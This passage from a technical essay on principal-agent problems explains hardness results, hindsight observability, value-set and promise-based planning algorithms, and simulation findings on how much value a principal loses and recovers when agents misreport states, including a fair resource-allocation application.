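She doesn't need to randomise either. The value of a randomised plan that ignores the reports is an average over its possible action sequences, and at least one of them does at least as well as that average. Her best plan is therefore a fixed list of "true" and "false", and its value is the share of clauses that hold. Finding that value means solving the MAX-SAT puzzle.

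The argument depends on the agent being patient. If the agent were myopic but had the same valuations, the principal could earn the full 1 in the example. In the first period, she sets x₁ to false after a report of c₁ and to true after a report of c₂, which is what the agent wants in each case. After a report of c₃, she sets x₁ by tossing a coin. The agent has no reason to lie, although it is indifferent when the clause is c₃. The principal earns nothing in the first period if the clause is c₁ or c₂, but she learns the clause and can satisfy it in the second.

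### What the theorem rules out

Suppose an efficient algorithm could produce a short program that gave the action of a nearly optimal incentive-compatible plan after any history. The principal could give the program a report of c₁ in every period and write down the actions. She would do at least as well with this constant report as with honest reports, because under such a plan honesty is the best strategy for the agent and so the worst for her. The list of actions would therefore satisfy, on average, at least as many clauses as the plan's value implies. Repeating this a few times and keeping the best list would give her a nearly optimal solution to the puzzle. Such an algorithm therefore can't exist unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems.

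The figure 7/8 comes from puzzles whose clauses each contain three different variables. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8, since only one of the eight combinations of values fails it. In 2001, Johan Håstad proved that reliably beating this share is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause. On these instances the principal can get 7/8 of the best value without any planning, so the difficulty of exact planning lowers her value by at most an eighth.

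She can lose far more on others. Suppose she plays several rounds, with a new clause drawn in each, and earns 1 at the end only if she has satisfied all of them. If the best assignment satisfies a share v of the clauses, the best plan for k rounds earns vᵏ. Telling v = 1 apart from v just above 7/8 is NP-hard. With six rounds, the two cases are worth 1 and about 0.45, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee half of the best value. With more rounds, the same argument rules out guaranteeing any smaller fixed fraction.

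This agrees with older results on *partially observable* MDPs, in which the planner has only partial information about the state. Zhang and Conitzer adapted their construction from that literature. A principal facing an agent with opposed interests is the extreme case, a planner with no information about the state. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for several versions of these problems, efficient algorithms either provably cannot or are unlikely to guarantee a policy within any constant factor of the best.

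The theorem covers the worst case when the horizon can grow. For any fixed number of periods, the linear program can still be solved in polynomial time. The hard instances also combine opposed interests with a state the principal never sees, even afterwards. With identical valuations, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which is easy for any horizon. The proof does not establish how hard the cases in between are.

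### Learning the truth one period late

A company might audit its research group at the end of each year. The audit comes too late for that year's decision, but by the next decision the company knows what really happened. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* calls this *hindsight observability* and assumes that, at the end of each period, both parties learn the true state and everything else that happened.

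With hindsight, the principal in the MAX-SAT example would learn the clause after the first period and could then choose x₂ to suit it, earning the full 1. The hardness proof relies on her having to find one assignment for all the clauses, but with hindsight only her first action has to work for all of them. The efficient algorithm for this setting therefore does not contradict the theorem.

Even if she learns the truth afterwards, she has only the report when she acts, so the incentive problem remains. In the one-period running example, she would still earn 0.8. But if there are later periods, she can punish an agent that lied without also punishing an honest agent that made the same report.

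For example, add a second period to the running example in which a₁ is worth 0.2 to the principal and 1 to the agent in both states, and a₂ is worth nothing to either. Without hindsight, the principal's best plan for the second period is to take a₁ if the first report was s₂ and a₂ if it was s₁. This makes the agent honest, but she gives up 0.2 half the time and earns 1.1. With hindsight, she can take a₁ in the second period unless the agent has lied. An agent in s₂ then gets 1 whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie. She never has to punish it, and earns 1.2.

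### Planning with pairs of values

The algorithm in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* works backwards, as for an ordinary MDP, but tracks both parties' values. For each period and each possible previous state and action, it computes the *inducible value set*, the set of all pairs (principal's value, agent's value) that some plan can achieve from that period on when the agent responds in its own interest.

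In the second period of the example, the principal can take a₁ with any probability p, which gives the pair (0.2p, p). The inducible value set is therefore the line segment from (0, 0) to (0.2, 1). In the first period, she chooses an action for each report and a point on this segment for each thing she might learn in hindsight. Under her best plan, she chooses (0.2, 1) if the report was true and (0, 0) if it was false. This plan gives the pair (1.2, 1.5) over both periods.

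In general, a pair belongs to a period's set if the principal can find a rule for that period, and a continuation pair for every combination of true state, report and action, that satisfy these conditions:

- The current values and the continuation pairs add up to the required pair when the agent is honest.
- The agent can't gain by lying, counting the continuation that would follow the lie.
- Every continuation pair belongs to the next period's set.

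The conditions multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown continuation values. The algorithm makes the conditions linear by treating each product as a single unknown, much as Zhang and Conitzer do with whole histories.

With hindsight, fewer sets are needed because all histories of the same length that end in the same true state and action leave the same possibilities open. With two states, two actions and ten periods, about 40 sets are enough, however many histories there are. Without hindsight, the principal would again need a separate value for the agent in each possible true state.

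Each set is a convex polygon, but its number of corners could multiply from one period to the next. To limit this growth, the algorithm cuts the polygon at evenly spaced levels of the principal's value and finds the agent's lowest and highest values at each level. It adds the two points where the agent's value is lowest and highest overall, then keeps only the convex hull of all these points.

If the levels are δ apart, the principal loses at most δ in each period. To lose at most ε in total over T periods, she sets δ = ε/T. With ten periods, values between 0 and 1 in each period, and ε = 0.1, this gives 1,001 levels and at most 2,004 points for each polygon. The whole computation takes time polynomial in 1/ε, T and the size of the model.

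The agent's value must stay exact, because even a tiny error in it could make a lie profitable and change the agent's behaviour completely. An error in the principal's value reduces her payoff by only that amount. So for every pair in the original polygon, the simplified one contains a pair with exactly the same value for the agent and a value at most δ lower for the principal.

To carry out the plan, the principal starts from the pair with the highest value to her and solves the conditions for the first period. This gives her a rule for acting and a continuation pair for each possible outcome. After seeing the outcome, she takes the matching pair as her new target and repeats the calculation. She never has to write out the whole plan, even though it can depend on the whole history.

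### Who has to learn the truth

The model in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* also allows the principal to have private information and the agent to act. Without hindsight, the model includes all partially observable MDPs. Solving these is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

An appendix extends this claim to the case where only the agent observes the state and only the principal acts. Its argument relies on the two having opposed interests, which makes the reports useless. This supports only NP-hardness, because a plan is then just a list of T actions, and the principal can quickly calculate the value of any given list.

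Exact planning can be intractable even when the principal sees everything, if the agent doesn't see the state. Suppose the agent can choose between a project it would do alone and one the principal would help with. The principal wants it to choose the second, but with as little help from her as possible. She therefore has to know how much the agent could earn alone, and working that out may require solving a partially observable MDP. In the company's case, the research group already knows its own state, so only the company needs the audit.

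Later work applies the same idea to other problems. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) covers games with several players and no final period, where a principal recommends actions and all the players see the state. With n players, each pair of values becomes a list of n + 1 values. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* had already noted that its algorithms remain efficient for any fixed number of agents if the principal tolerates small gains from deviating. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses sets of value pairs for a planner who faces constraints. The planner again computes a nearly optimal policy's action probabilities for one history at a time, because storing them for every history may be infeasible.

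### Remembering only what the agent is owed

When the principal can see the state but not the agent's actions, she can compress the history further. In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, the agent takes costly actions in an MDP, and the principal pays it according to the resulting state. One of the paper's examples amounts to two jobs done in sequence.

On the first job, effort costs the agent 1/4 and produces a success worth 1 to the principal. Without effort, the job fails. On the second job, success is worth 2 to the principal. Careful work costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, while casual work costs 1/8 and succeeds half the time. The agent can also do nothing, at no cost.

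Under a memoryless plan, the principal has to pay for each job separately. It pays 1/4 for the first job. It must pay 3/4 for success on the second, because the agent would prefer casual work at any lower payment. At 3/4, careful work leaves the agent with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, and casual work leaves it with the same amount, ½ × 3/4 − 1/8 = 1/4. The principal earns (1 − 1/4) + (2 − 3/4) = 2.

The principal can do better by offering the second payment only if the agent succeeded at the first job. The agent then makes an effort on the first job without direct payment, because it will get its 1/4 back on the second. She now earns 1 + (2 − 3/4) = 2.25.

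When the second job starts, she doesn't need to remember how the first one went, only whether she owes the agent 1/4 or nothing. A *promise-form policy* generalises this. It bases its action on the period, the current state and a single number ι, the total value that the agent can still expect if it follows the principal's recommendations. After each period, it updates the number so that

ι = expected payment − cost of the recommended action + expected next promise.

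No history-dependent policy earns more than the best promise-form policy. Suppose two histories end in the same state in the same period, with the same amount owed to the agent. If the continuation after one is better for the principal, she can use it after both. The agent's total stays the same, so its earlier incentives don't change. This replacement isn't safe when the agent could have lied about the state.

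To find a good policy, the algorithm works backwards and approximates a Pareto frontier for each state, much as for agents that can quit, but only at promises on an evenly spaced grid. Rounding may leave the agent with a gain of up to ε from ignoring a recommendation. To deal with this, the principal replaces each payment p by

(1 − √ε) · p + √ε · r,

where r is her own reward from the resulting state. By giving the agent a small share of her reward, she makes sure that its best response costs her no more than (T + 1)√ε in total, however it breaks ties.

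The running time is polynomial, but the bounds can be large. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 over ten periods, ε must be about 0.00008 and the promises must be about 0.0000002 apart. If no single payment can exceed 1, there are then about 48 million possible promises for each state. A coarser grid may work well in a particular problem, but this guarantee would not cover it.

### When remembering less makes planning harder

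Restricting the principal's memory can make her problem harder to solve. In the persuasion problem studied by Gan and colleagues, the principal has the information and the agent acts, and her signals depend only on the current state and what she has just observed. If she has private information in λ states, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/λ of the best value against an agent that looks ahead, unless P = NP. The problem remains inapproximable if she can remember any fixed number of past periods. But if she can use the whole history, then over a finite horizon she can use inducible value sets to get as close to the best value as she likes.

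Gan and colleagues also give a simpler strategy that needs only one step of memory. The principal gives advice as long as the agent follows it, and stops permanently if the agent disobeys. She calculates the advice as if the agent expected no further information from her. An agent that looks ahead then has no reason to disobey, since it would lose all future advice. In one of their examples, revealing everything earns the principal 6 against a myopic agent but only 4/3 against one that looks ahead, because that agent keeps looping to collect more information. The threat of losing advice prevents this. The strategy may not be optimal, but the principal can compute it in polynomial time, and it guarantees her as much as she could earn from an agent that didn't take her future advice into account.

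## How much value is lost and recovered in simulated environments

Zhang and Conitzer ran their algorithms on random environments to get some idea of how much a principal would typically lose by trusting the reports, and how much of that loss she could avoid. The hardness theorem and the examples so far are poor guides to this, because the theorem concerns the worst problems she could face and most of the examples are small, with convenient numbers.

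### The random environments

For each period, state and action, Zhang and Conitzer drew the principal's valuation uniformly at random between 0 and 1. To set the probabilities of the initial states and of each next state, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 for every state and divided each number by the sum. The draws are independent, so a state that is good for the principal in one period may be bad for her in the next.

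The agent's valuations depend partly on the principal's:

vₜᴬ(s, a) = η · vₜᴾ(s, a) + (1 − |η|) · r,

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each period, state and action. The *alignment parameter* η runs from −1 to 1. At η = 1 the two parties have identical valuations, at η = 0 their valuations are unrelated, and at η = −1 they are exactly opposed.

Between these points, η differs from the ordinary correlation between the two valuations, which is η / √(η² + (1 − |η|)²). For example, η = 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.71, and η = −0.25 gives about −0.32.

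In each environment, they calculated what the principal earns from five pairings of a plan with an agent.

| Principal's plan | Agent |
|---|---|
| Truthful-report plan | Always honest |
| Truthful-report plan | Strategic and patient |
| Truthful-report plan | Strategic and myopic |
| Best plan against a patient agent | Strategic and patient |
| Best plan against a myopic agent | Strategic and myopic |

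The pairing with an honest agent gives the truthful benchmark, and the other results are percentages of it. Payments were not allowed, and each plotted point is an average over ten runs.

They ran two sets of experiments. The first used two states and two actions and varied the horizon, while the second fixed the horizon at two periods and increased the numbers of states and actions. Increasing everything at once would soon have required a lot of computation, because the linear program for a patient agent grows quickly.

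### What each plan earned

The table gives the approximate percentages that Zhang and Conitzer report. The last column is the *recovered share*, the part of the loss from strategic reporting that the incentive-aware plan recovers. If the truthful-report plan earns 75% of the benchmark and the incentive-aware plan earns 95%, the recovered share is 20 of the 25 lost points, or 80%.

| Environment | η | Truthful-report plan | Incentive-aware plan | Recovered share |
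|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 actions, various horizons | −1 | 75% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 states, 2 actions, various horizons | 0 | 85% | 95% | 67% |
| More states and actions, 2 periods | −1 | below 20% | 70% | 63–70% |
| More states and actions, 2 periods | 0 | 50% | 70% or more | 40% or more |

The range in the third row runs from a truthful-report plan that earns 20% to one that earns nothing. The paper gives no separate percentage for the incentive-aware plan in the last row, but that plan's results rise with η, so it should earn at least as much at η = 0 as at η = −1.

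The recovered shares are less precise than they look because they come from rounded percentages. If each percentage in the first two rows could be off by up to one point, the 80% could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, and the 67% from 57% to 75%.

Even so, the recovered share is a better measure than the percentage of the benchmark, which changes when a constant is added to every valuation. If every valuation in the two-state environments were higher by 1, the principal would choose the same plans and the agent would tell the same lies, but the truthful-report plan would earn 90% of the benchmark at η = −1 instead of 75%. The recovered share would not change, because the added amount cancels out of both differences in its formula.

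Both kinds of plan earn more as η rises, but the incentive-aware plans depend on η much less. In larger environments, the truthful-report plan does much worse, and the gap between it and the incentive-aware plans widens.

### A calculation for two states and two actions

A one-period calculation, which is not in Zhang and Conitzer's paper, accounts for most of these numbers. Suppose there are two states and two actions, with random valuations as above. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, and the smaller is 1/3. If the agent reports truthfully, the principal takes the better action in each state, so the truthful benchmark is 2/3.

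Half the time, the same action is best for her in both states. The menu then contains only that action, so lying has no effect and she still earns 2/3. The other half of the time, both actions are on the menu. An opposed agent then gets her to take the worse one in each state, and she earns 1/3. Her average is

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2,

which is 75% of the benchmark. This is also what she would earn by tossing a coin to choose her action.

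If the agent's preferences are unrelated to hers, it is equally likely to want either action. When both are on the menu, she therefore earns 1/2 on average instead of 1/3, and her overall average is

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12,

or 87.5% of the benchmark. The simulations gave about 85%.

The principal could also ignore the reports and take whichever action has the higher expected value over the two states. If the states are equally likely, this earns 37/60 on average, or 92.5% of the benchmark. If one state is more likely, she can choose the action that suits it and be wrong less often. Averaged over random initial probabilities like those in the simulations, a fixed action earns about 0.629, or 94% of the benchmark.

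One possible draw shows how this works. Suppose the states are equally likely and the principal's valuations are as follows.

| State | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| s₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With true reports, the planner earns ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8. An opposed agent always reports the wrong state, so she earns only ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.35. If she always takes a₁, she earns ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6, recovering 0.25 of the 0.45 she lost. If a₁ had been better in both states, there would have been no loss to recover.

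### How much of the recovery comes from ignoring the reports

When a patient agent's interests are exactly opposed to the principal's (η = −1), no plan that uses the agent's reports can beat the best plan that ignores them. All of the value recovered in this case therefore comes from ignoring the reports, and the 95% and 70% figures are what the principal can earn without any information from the agent.

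Ignoring the reports also accounts for most of the recovery at η = 0, at least in the one-period calculation. A fixed action earns 94% of the benchmark whatever the agent wants. It earns less than the benchmark only when the principal's best action differs between the two states. In a quarter of those cases, the agent ranks the actions as the principal does in both states, so she can safely follow its reports. In the other three quarters, no incentive-compatible plan does better than a fixed action. The best plan therefore recovers a quarter of the remaining 6 percentage points and earns about 96%.

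This is about 8 points more than the truthful-report plan's 87.5%, and about 7 of those points come from ignoring the reports. The incentive-aware results in the simulations vary little with η because they can't fall below what a fixed action earns, which is already close to the benchmark when there are only two states and two actions.

The same calculation can be extended to other values of η.

| η | Truthful-report plan | Ignoring the reports |
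|---|---|---|
| −1 | 75% | 94% |
| −0.5 | 79% | 94% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 94% |

The plan that takes the reports at face value and the plan that ignores them earn the same at an η of about 0.4. Above that level, a principal who can't compute the incentive-aware plan does better by taking the reports at face value. The agent still lies sometimes, but mostly when the two actions are worth nearly the same to the principal. Below 0.4, the principal does better by ignoring the reports, even if the agent's preferences are positively correlated with hers.

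None of Zhang and Conitzer's five pairings includes a plan that ignores the reports. Including one would have let them separate the value of denying the agent a choice from the value of giving it a reason to be honest.

### Why the loss grows with the number of actions

With more states and actions, the truthful-report plan's menu has more actions, so an opposed agent can choose a worse one. Suppose the menu in one period contains m actions. One is the best action for the true state and has value M. The others are on the menu because they are best in some other state, so their values in the true state are random numbers between 0 and M.

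The worst of the m − 1 other actions is worth M/m on average, so an opposed agent leaves the principal with 1/m of the benchmark. An agent with unrelated preferences is equally likely to choose any of the m actions. It picks the best one with probability 1/m and otherwise one worth M/2 on average, which leaves her with ½ × (1 + 1/m) of the benchmark.

The table averages these results over the possible menus. It also gives the value of the best fixed action when all states are equally likely.

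| States and actions (n of each) | Average menu size | Truthful-report plan, opposed agent | Truthful-report plan, unrelated preferences | Best fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 31% | 66% | 78% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 16% | 58% | 70% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 8% | 54% | 65% |

The row for ten states and actions is close to the results for the larger simulated environments. In those environments, the truthful-report plan achieved below 20% at η = −1 and about 50% at η = 0, while the incentive-aware plan achieved about 70% at η = −1. The main discrepancy is at η = 0, where the row shows 58% rather than about 50%. A somewhat larger environment would reduce this discrepancy but would also lower the value of the best fixed action.

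A random choice among all ten actions would earn 55% of the benchmark. The truthful-report plan earns far less than this against an opposed agent, and only a little more when the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's. The principal's calculation of the best action for each state has almost no value, because the agent decides which of those actions she takes.

The fixed action also earns less as the environment grows, because no single action is good in many states. For very large n, its value falls towards 50% of the benchmark. Incentive-aware planning therefore cannot always reach the 70% found in the simulations, even in random environments. Against an opposed and patient agent, that percentage would fall as the number of states and actions grows.

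### Why a longer horizon changes little

In the simulations with two states and two actions, the incentive-aware plans' percentages barely changed as the horizon grew, even though the hardness theorem might suggest that the loss from strategic reporting builds up over time. Zhang and Conitzer conclude that in random environments, a long horizon only mildly increases the loss from conflicting interests.

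This is partly because the environments were generated with new valuations in every period, so each period resembles the one-period problem above. The principal's total and the benchmark therefore both grow roughly in proportion to T, and the ratio between them hardly changes.

Today's action affects the chances of tomorrow's states, but with random transitions this effect is small. In the second-to-last period of a two-state environment, the two actions differ by 1/3 on average in immediate value to the principal, but by only about 0.07 in the value she can expect in the last period. With ten states, the difference in expected future value is only about 0.02, because each action leads to a mixture of many states that are worth similar amounts.

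The larger simulated environments, which lasted two periods, were therefore close to pairs of separate one-period problems. They tested the effect of a large menu much more than the effect of planning ahead.

In the random environments, a single lie rarely has lasting effects, because the process can usually move from a bad state to a good one in the next period. The effects would probably last longer in a company's research programme, where a group that falls badly behind in its first year may still be behind in its fourth. A false report that denies a group staff early on may lower the company's value in every later year.

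### Patient and myopic agents

The principal could earn almost the same from a patient agent as from a myopic one if she used the right plan for each. The differences grew with the horizon, and which agent earned her more depended on η.

At η = −1, she earned noticeably more from the myopic agent than from the patient one. Zhang and Conitzer point out that only a patient agent has interests truly opposed to hers, because a myopic agent doesn't care what she will earn later. She can therefore use a myopic agent's earlier reports against it, as in the example with the extra period.

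By the one-period calculation, knowing the previous state in a two-state environment is worth roughly 1% of the benchmark in each period after the first. This excludes any gain from using that knowledge to steer the process towards better states. Part of the advantage also depends on how the agent behaves when it is indifferent. In half of all two-state periods, an opposed agent prefers the same action in both states, so without payments the principal cannot make honesty strictly better for it in that period.

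The gap shrank as η rose and disappeared at about η = −0.25. Above that point, the principal earned more with the patient agent. At η = 1, she earned the full benchmark with a patient agent and slightly less with a myopic one, even using the best plan.

The patient agent becomes the better partner while its interests are still somewhat opposed to the principal's. At η = −0.25, the correlation between the two valuations is only about −0.32, so about 90% of the variation in the agent's valuations is unrelated to the principal's. She therefore has many chances to reward honest reports with later actions, which works only with a patient agent. Zhang and Conitzer describe this as a middle ground where cooperation is more beneficial in the long run than exploitation.

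They leave open whether anyone can prove that a patient agent is better when interests are not too opposed, or work out exactly where the change occurs. The −0.25 figure comes only from their random environments. Other transition probabilities or valuations could shift it, for instance by giving the principal fewer useful rewards to offer in later periods.

The simulations also cover a myopic agent that shares the principal's valuations but lies to get a better action now at the expense of the future. Zhang and Conitzer found that the plan that assumes truthful reports loses value with such an agent, especially in two-state environments with longer horizons. The best plan against a myopic agent recovered almost all of this loss.

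They say that this agent can "considerably hurt" the principal but give no percentage. Judging from the one-period figures, the average loss should be small. The agent makes the wrong choice only if the two actions have similar immediate values, the future effects favour the other action, and the one it wants is on the menu. With two states and two actions, the average loss is about 0.003 per period, or half a percent of the benchmark. The loss can be much larger when the best action's benefits come later, as in the earlier investment example.

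### A similar experiment with the roles reversed

Gan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their persuasion problem, in which the principal has the information and the agent takes the actions. They set the agent's rewards with the same formula, and most of their random environments had ten states, ten actions and ten possible values of the principal's information. They compared the best signals with sending no signals and with full control of the agent's actions.

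The principal earned much more by sending the best signals than by sending none, and the gap appeared to widen as the two parties' interests became more aligned. When η was zero or higher, the best signals earned her nearly as much as full control would. A principal with information to share can therefore do very well even if the agent's preferences are unrelated to hers.

Whether the agent was myopic or looked ahead made very little difference, as in Zhang and Conitzer's simulations. Gan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the random environments, in which all actions have the same expected future rewards. An agent that looks ahead therefore has little reason to behave differently from a myopic one.

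Another experiment used a more structured problem, in which a driver crosses a network of 20 junctions and about 100 roads while a planner who knows how congested the roads are tries to influence the route. Each choice of road determines which roads the driver can take next. The results were broadly similar, but the gaps between the strategies were narrower for drivers who looked ahead than for myopic ones. This difference was barely visible in the random environments, which suggests that they understate how much an agent's patience matters.

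### How far the results can be trusted

Zhang and Conitzer describe their experiments as a proof of concept. They plot the results and summarise them with approximate percentages. They show no error bars, whereas Gan and colleagues averaged at least 20 environments per point and showed standard deviations. In the conference version's checklist, Zhang and Conitzer marked the questions about code, error bars and computing resources as not applicable.

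Each point averages only ten runs, so it can differ a good deal from the true value by chance. With one period, two states and an opposed agent, the truthful-report plan earns the full benchmark in half of all environments and about half of it on average in the others. The average over ten environments therefore has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With five periods, the standard error falls to about 4 percentage points, because each environment contains more random draws. The gap between 75% and 95% is too large to be due to chance, but the results don't show whether the true figure at η = 0 is 85% or 87.5%.

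The exact crossover point, near η = −0.25, is also uncertain, since it depends on small differences between two plans. Running both plans on the same environments would make the comparison more precise, because an environment that is unusually good for one plan is likely to be good for the other too.

The experiments also tested each incentive-aware plan only against the kind of agent it was designed for. They don't show what happens if a principal plans for a myopic agent but faces a patient one, a mistake that can leave her worse off than if she had ignored the reports.

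### When little can be recovered

Random valuations also favour incentive-aware planning, but many real problems may not. In a single period of the conflict that Zhang and Conitzer use in their proofs about memoryless plans, for example, the principal earns 1 if her action matches the state, and the agent earns 1 if it does not. The state is equally likely to be any of n.

The principal would earn 1 if the agent reported truthfully. When she plans as if the reports are truthful, the agent names a wrong state and she earns 0. Since their interests are opposed, her best plan is to ignore the reports, and any fixed action matches the state with probability 1/n, where n is the number of states. She recovers 1/n of the lost value, which is 50% with two states, 10% with ten and 1% with a hundred.

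With ten states and ten actions, random valuations gave a recovered share of about 65% in the one-period calculation. The share is higher than in the matching problem because the agent can make the outcome much worse than a fixed action would. When valuations are random, the available actions range from good to very bad, and an opposed agent picks the worst. A fixed action is usually not the best one for the true state, but it is rarely the worst, so the planner gains a lot by taking the choice away from the agent. In the matching problem, all wrong actions are equally bad. A fixed action is wrong in nine states out of ten, and in those states the planner earns no more than if the agent had chosen.

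Raising the value of a wrong action would make both plans look better without increasing the share of the loss that the best plan recovers. With ten states, if a wrong action were worth 0.9 to the principal instead of 0, the truthful-report plan would earn 90% of the benchmark and the best plan 91%. The best plan would still recover only 10% of the loss.

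## Dividing a limited budget among people who report their own needs

In the random environments, one period's action had little effect on the next. But when a principal gives out a limited stock, one recipient's exaggeration leaves less for everyone who comes later. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks, and it allocated supplies based on the needs healthcare facilities reported.

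*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) calculates what a principal loses in such a setting by announcing the rule that would be best if every report were true. Earlier work often assumed that agents report honestly. In *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework* (2023), for instance, a supplier divides a limited budget among "truthful agents".

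### The model

The principal starts with a stock B₁ and visits n agents in a fixed order. Each agent has a demand d between 0 and 1, which only that agent knows. The principal knows the distribution of demands. At each visit, she announces how much she will give for each possible report. The agent then reports a demand, and she hands over the amount announced for that report and moves on with what is left.

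An agent that needs d and receives x has the utility

min(x, d) − α · max(x − d, 0).

Each useful unit adds 1 to the agent's utility, and each surplus unit subtracts α, the *overage penalty*. If α = 0.5, an agent that needs 10 boxes and gets 12 has a utility of 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9.

The principal cares about fairness. She measures each agent's *fill rate*, the fraction of its demand that she meets, and the most she can achieve from agent i onwards with a stock of B is

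Vᵢ(B) = max E[ min( fill rate of agent i, Vᵢ₊₁(B − x) ) ].

At each visit, she therefore counts the lower of the present agent's fill rate and the value she can expect for the remaining agents. For the last agent, she counts only the fill rate.

Each agent reports only once, so the planner cannot reward honesty with a later action. This makes the agents effectively myopic, and the planner can compute her plan by working backwards from the last visit, one visit at a time.

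### Caps and gaps

Salamat and colleagues consider only rules without randomisation. By the taxation principle, an incentive-compatible rule then gives each agent its favourite amount from a fixed menu, and they work out which amount that is. An agent whose exact need is on the menu gets that amount. If its need falls in a gap between two amounts v and u, it gets the smaller amount v when its need is below

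(v + αu) / (1 + α)

and the larger amount u when its need is above this.

The simplest menu is a *cap*, which lets agents have any amount up to C. An agent that needs less than C gets what it needs, and one that needs more gets C however much it asks for, so neither gains by exaggerating. With two agents, a cap is the best rule if the overage penalty is small enough. A penalty of up to 1 is small enough if the density of the first agent's demand never decreases over the range the stock could cover.

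With a larger penalty, a menu with a gap can be better than a cap. In one example with a stock of 0.45 and a penalty of 10, the principal earns about 0.35 with the best cap, which is 0.169. She earns about 0.37 if she lets the first agent have either any amount up to 0.071 or exactly 0.176.

To find the best menu in general, Salamat and colleagues restrict the amounts to a grid. Even 20 possible amounts give over a million menus, but the point where an agent switches between two neighbouring amounts depends only on those two. Finding the best menu therefore reduces to finding the longest path through a network, which takes polynomial time.

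The truthful-report plan also caps what each agent can get. An agent can get any amount up to the cap by choosing what need to report, and the cap is the amount the principal intended for an agent in the greatest possible need.

### Why intermediate scarcity is worst

An example with invented numbers shows how the loss depends on the stock. Clinic A reports first. It almost always needs 10 boxes, but in rare emergencies it could need any number up to 30. Clinic B always needs 10.

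If the principal believes A's report of d and has too few boxes for both clinics, she gives them equal fill rates, so A gets a share d / (d + 10) of the stock. If she has 12 boxes and A honestly reports 10, each clinic gets 6. But if A reports 30, it gets 12 × 30/40 = 9 boxes and B gets 3.

| Stock | Boxes for A and B, honest report | Lower fill rate | Boxes for A and B, strategic report | Lower fill rate | Loss in percentage points |
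|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 20% | 3 and 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 40% | 6 and 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 12 | 6 and 6 | 60% | 9 and 3 | 30% | 30 |
| 16 | 8 and 8 | 80% | 10 and 6 | 60% | 20 |
| 20 | 10 and 10 | 100% | 10 and 10 | 100% | 0 |

With 4 boxes, B would get only 2 even if A were honest, so A's lie can't take much from B. With 16, A could get 12 by reporting 30, but it only wants 10. The loss is largest at 13⅓ boxes, where A gets exactly the 10 it needs by exaggerating as much as possible.

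This pattern appears only when the loss is measured in percentage points. As a share of the benchmark, the loss is one half at every stock up to 13⅓ boxes, so it is just as large under extreme scarcity.

### The simulations

Salamat and colleagues compared the truthful benchmark, which they call "first-best", with what two plans achieve against strategic agents in 1,440 scenarios. The first plan assumes truthful reports, and they call its value "naive". The second is the best incentive-compatible rule. Every scenario had three agents with the same demand distribution, which was flat, single-peaked or two-peaked. Average demand ranged from 0.05 to 0.20, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The overage penalty was 0.1, 1 or 5, and the stock ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the total expected demand.

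The loss from trusting the reports was largest at intermediate stocks, averaging 36.4 percentage points when the stock was 40% of expected demand and 34.0 points when it was 60%. If every agent needed the average amount, a 40% stock could fill only 40% of each agent's demand, so a loss of 36.4 points is severe.

In the random environments, the loss depended on how far the two parties' interests agreed and on how many actions the agent could obtain. Here the agents' preferences all have the same form, yet the loss ranges from very little to more than a third of full service as the stock changes. An average over many environments would not show this variation. A principal usually knows how much stock she has, so she can tell when the loss from strategic reporting is likely to be largest. She may find it harder to judge how closely an agent's interests match her own.

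### When a better rule helps most

The gain from the best incentive-compatible rule was larger when demand varied less. With an overage penalty of 0.1, the gain averaged 12.01 points at a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and 7.92 points at 1.5.

In the clinic example, with 12 boxes and a clinic A that almost always needs 10, a cap of 6 recovers nearly all of the 30-point loss. If A is instead equally likely to need 5 or 15, with other needs possible but rare, the benchmark is 64% and the truthful-report plan achieves 50%. The best cap, 7.2 boxes, achieves 59%, a gain of 9 points instead of 30. A lower cap would make A share more when it needs 5 but leave it too short when it needs 15.

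A higher overage penalty also helps, because it lets the principal leave gaps between the amounts she offers. In this example, she could offer A only 4 or 7.2 boxes, the amounts she would give for honest reports of 5 and 15. When A needs 5, it prefers 4 boxes to 7.2 as long as the penalty for each surplus box is at least 0.45. The principal then earns the full 64%. If the penalty is only 0.1, she has to raise the smaller shipment to 4.78 boxes to keep A honest, and earns about 60%.

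Menus with gaps waste some stock, since a clinic that needs 7 boxes gets 7.2. A higher penalty reduces waste because fewer agents choose more than they need.

In the simulations, though, the penalty made little difference. At a coefficient of variation of 1.5, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased the average gain only from 7.92 to 8.49 points. A cap yields the same gain whatever the penalty, so this increase must come from menus with gaps. The increase is small, which suggests that a well-chosen cap would achieve most of the gain, although Salamat and colleagues do not report results for caps separately.

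Dividing these gains by the losses above would not give the share recovered, because the gains are averages over all ten stock levels, including those where there was little to recover, while each loss is for a single level. Randomised rules might recover more.

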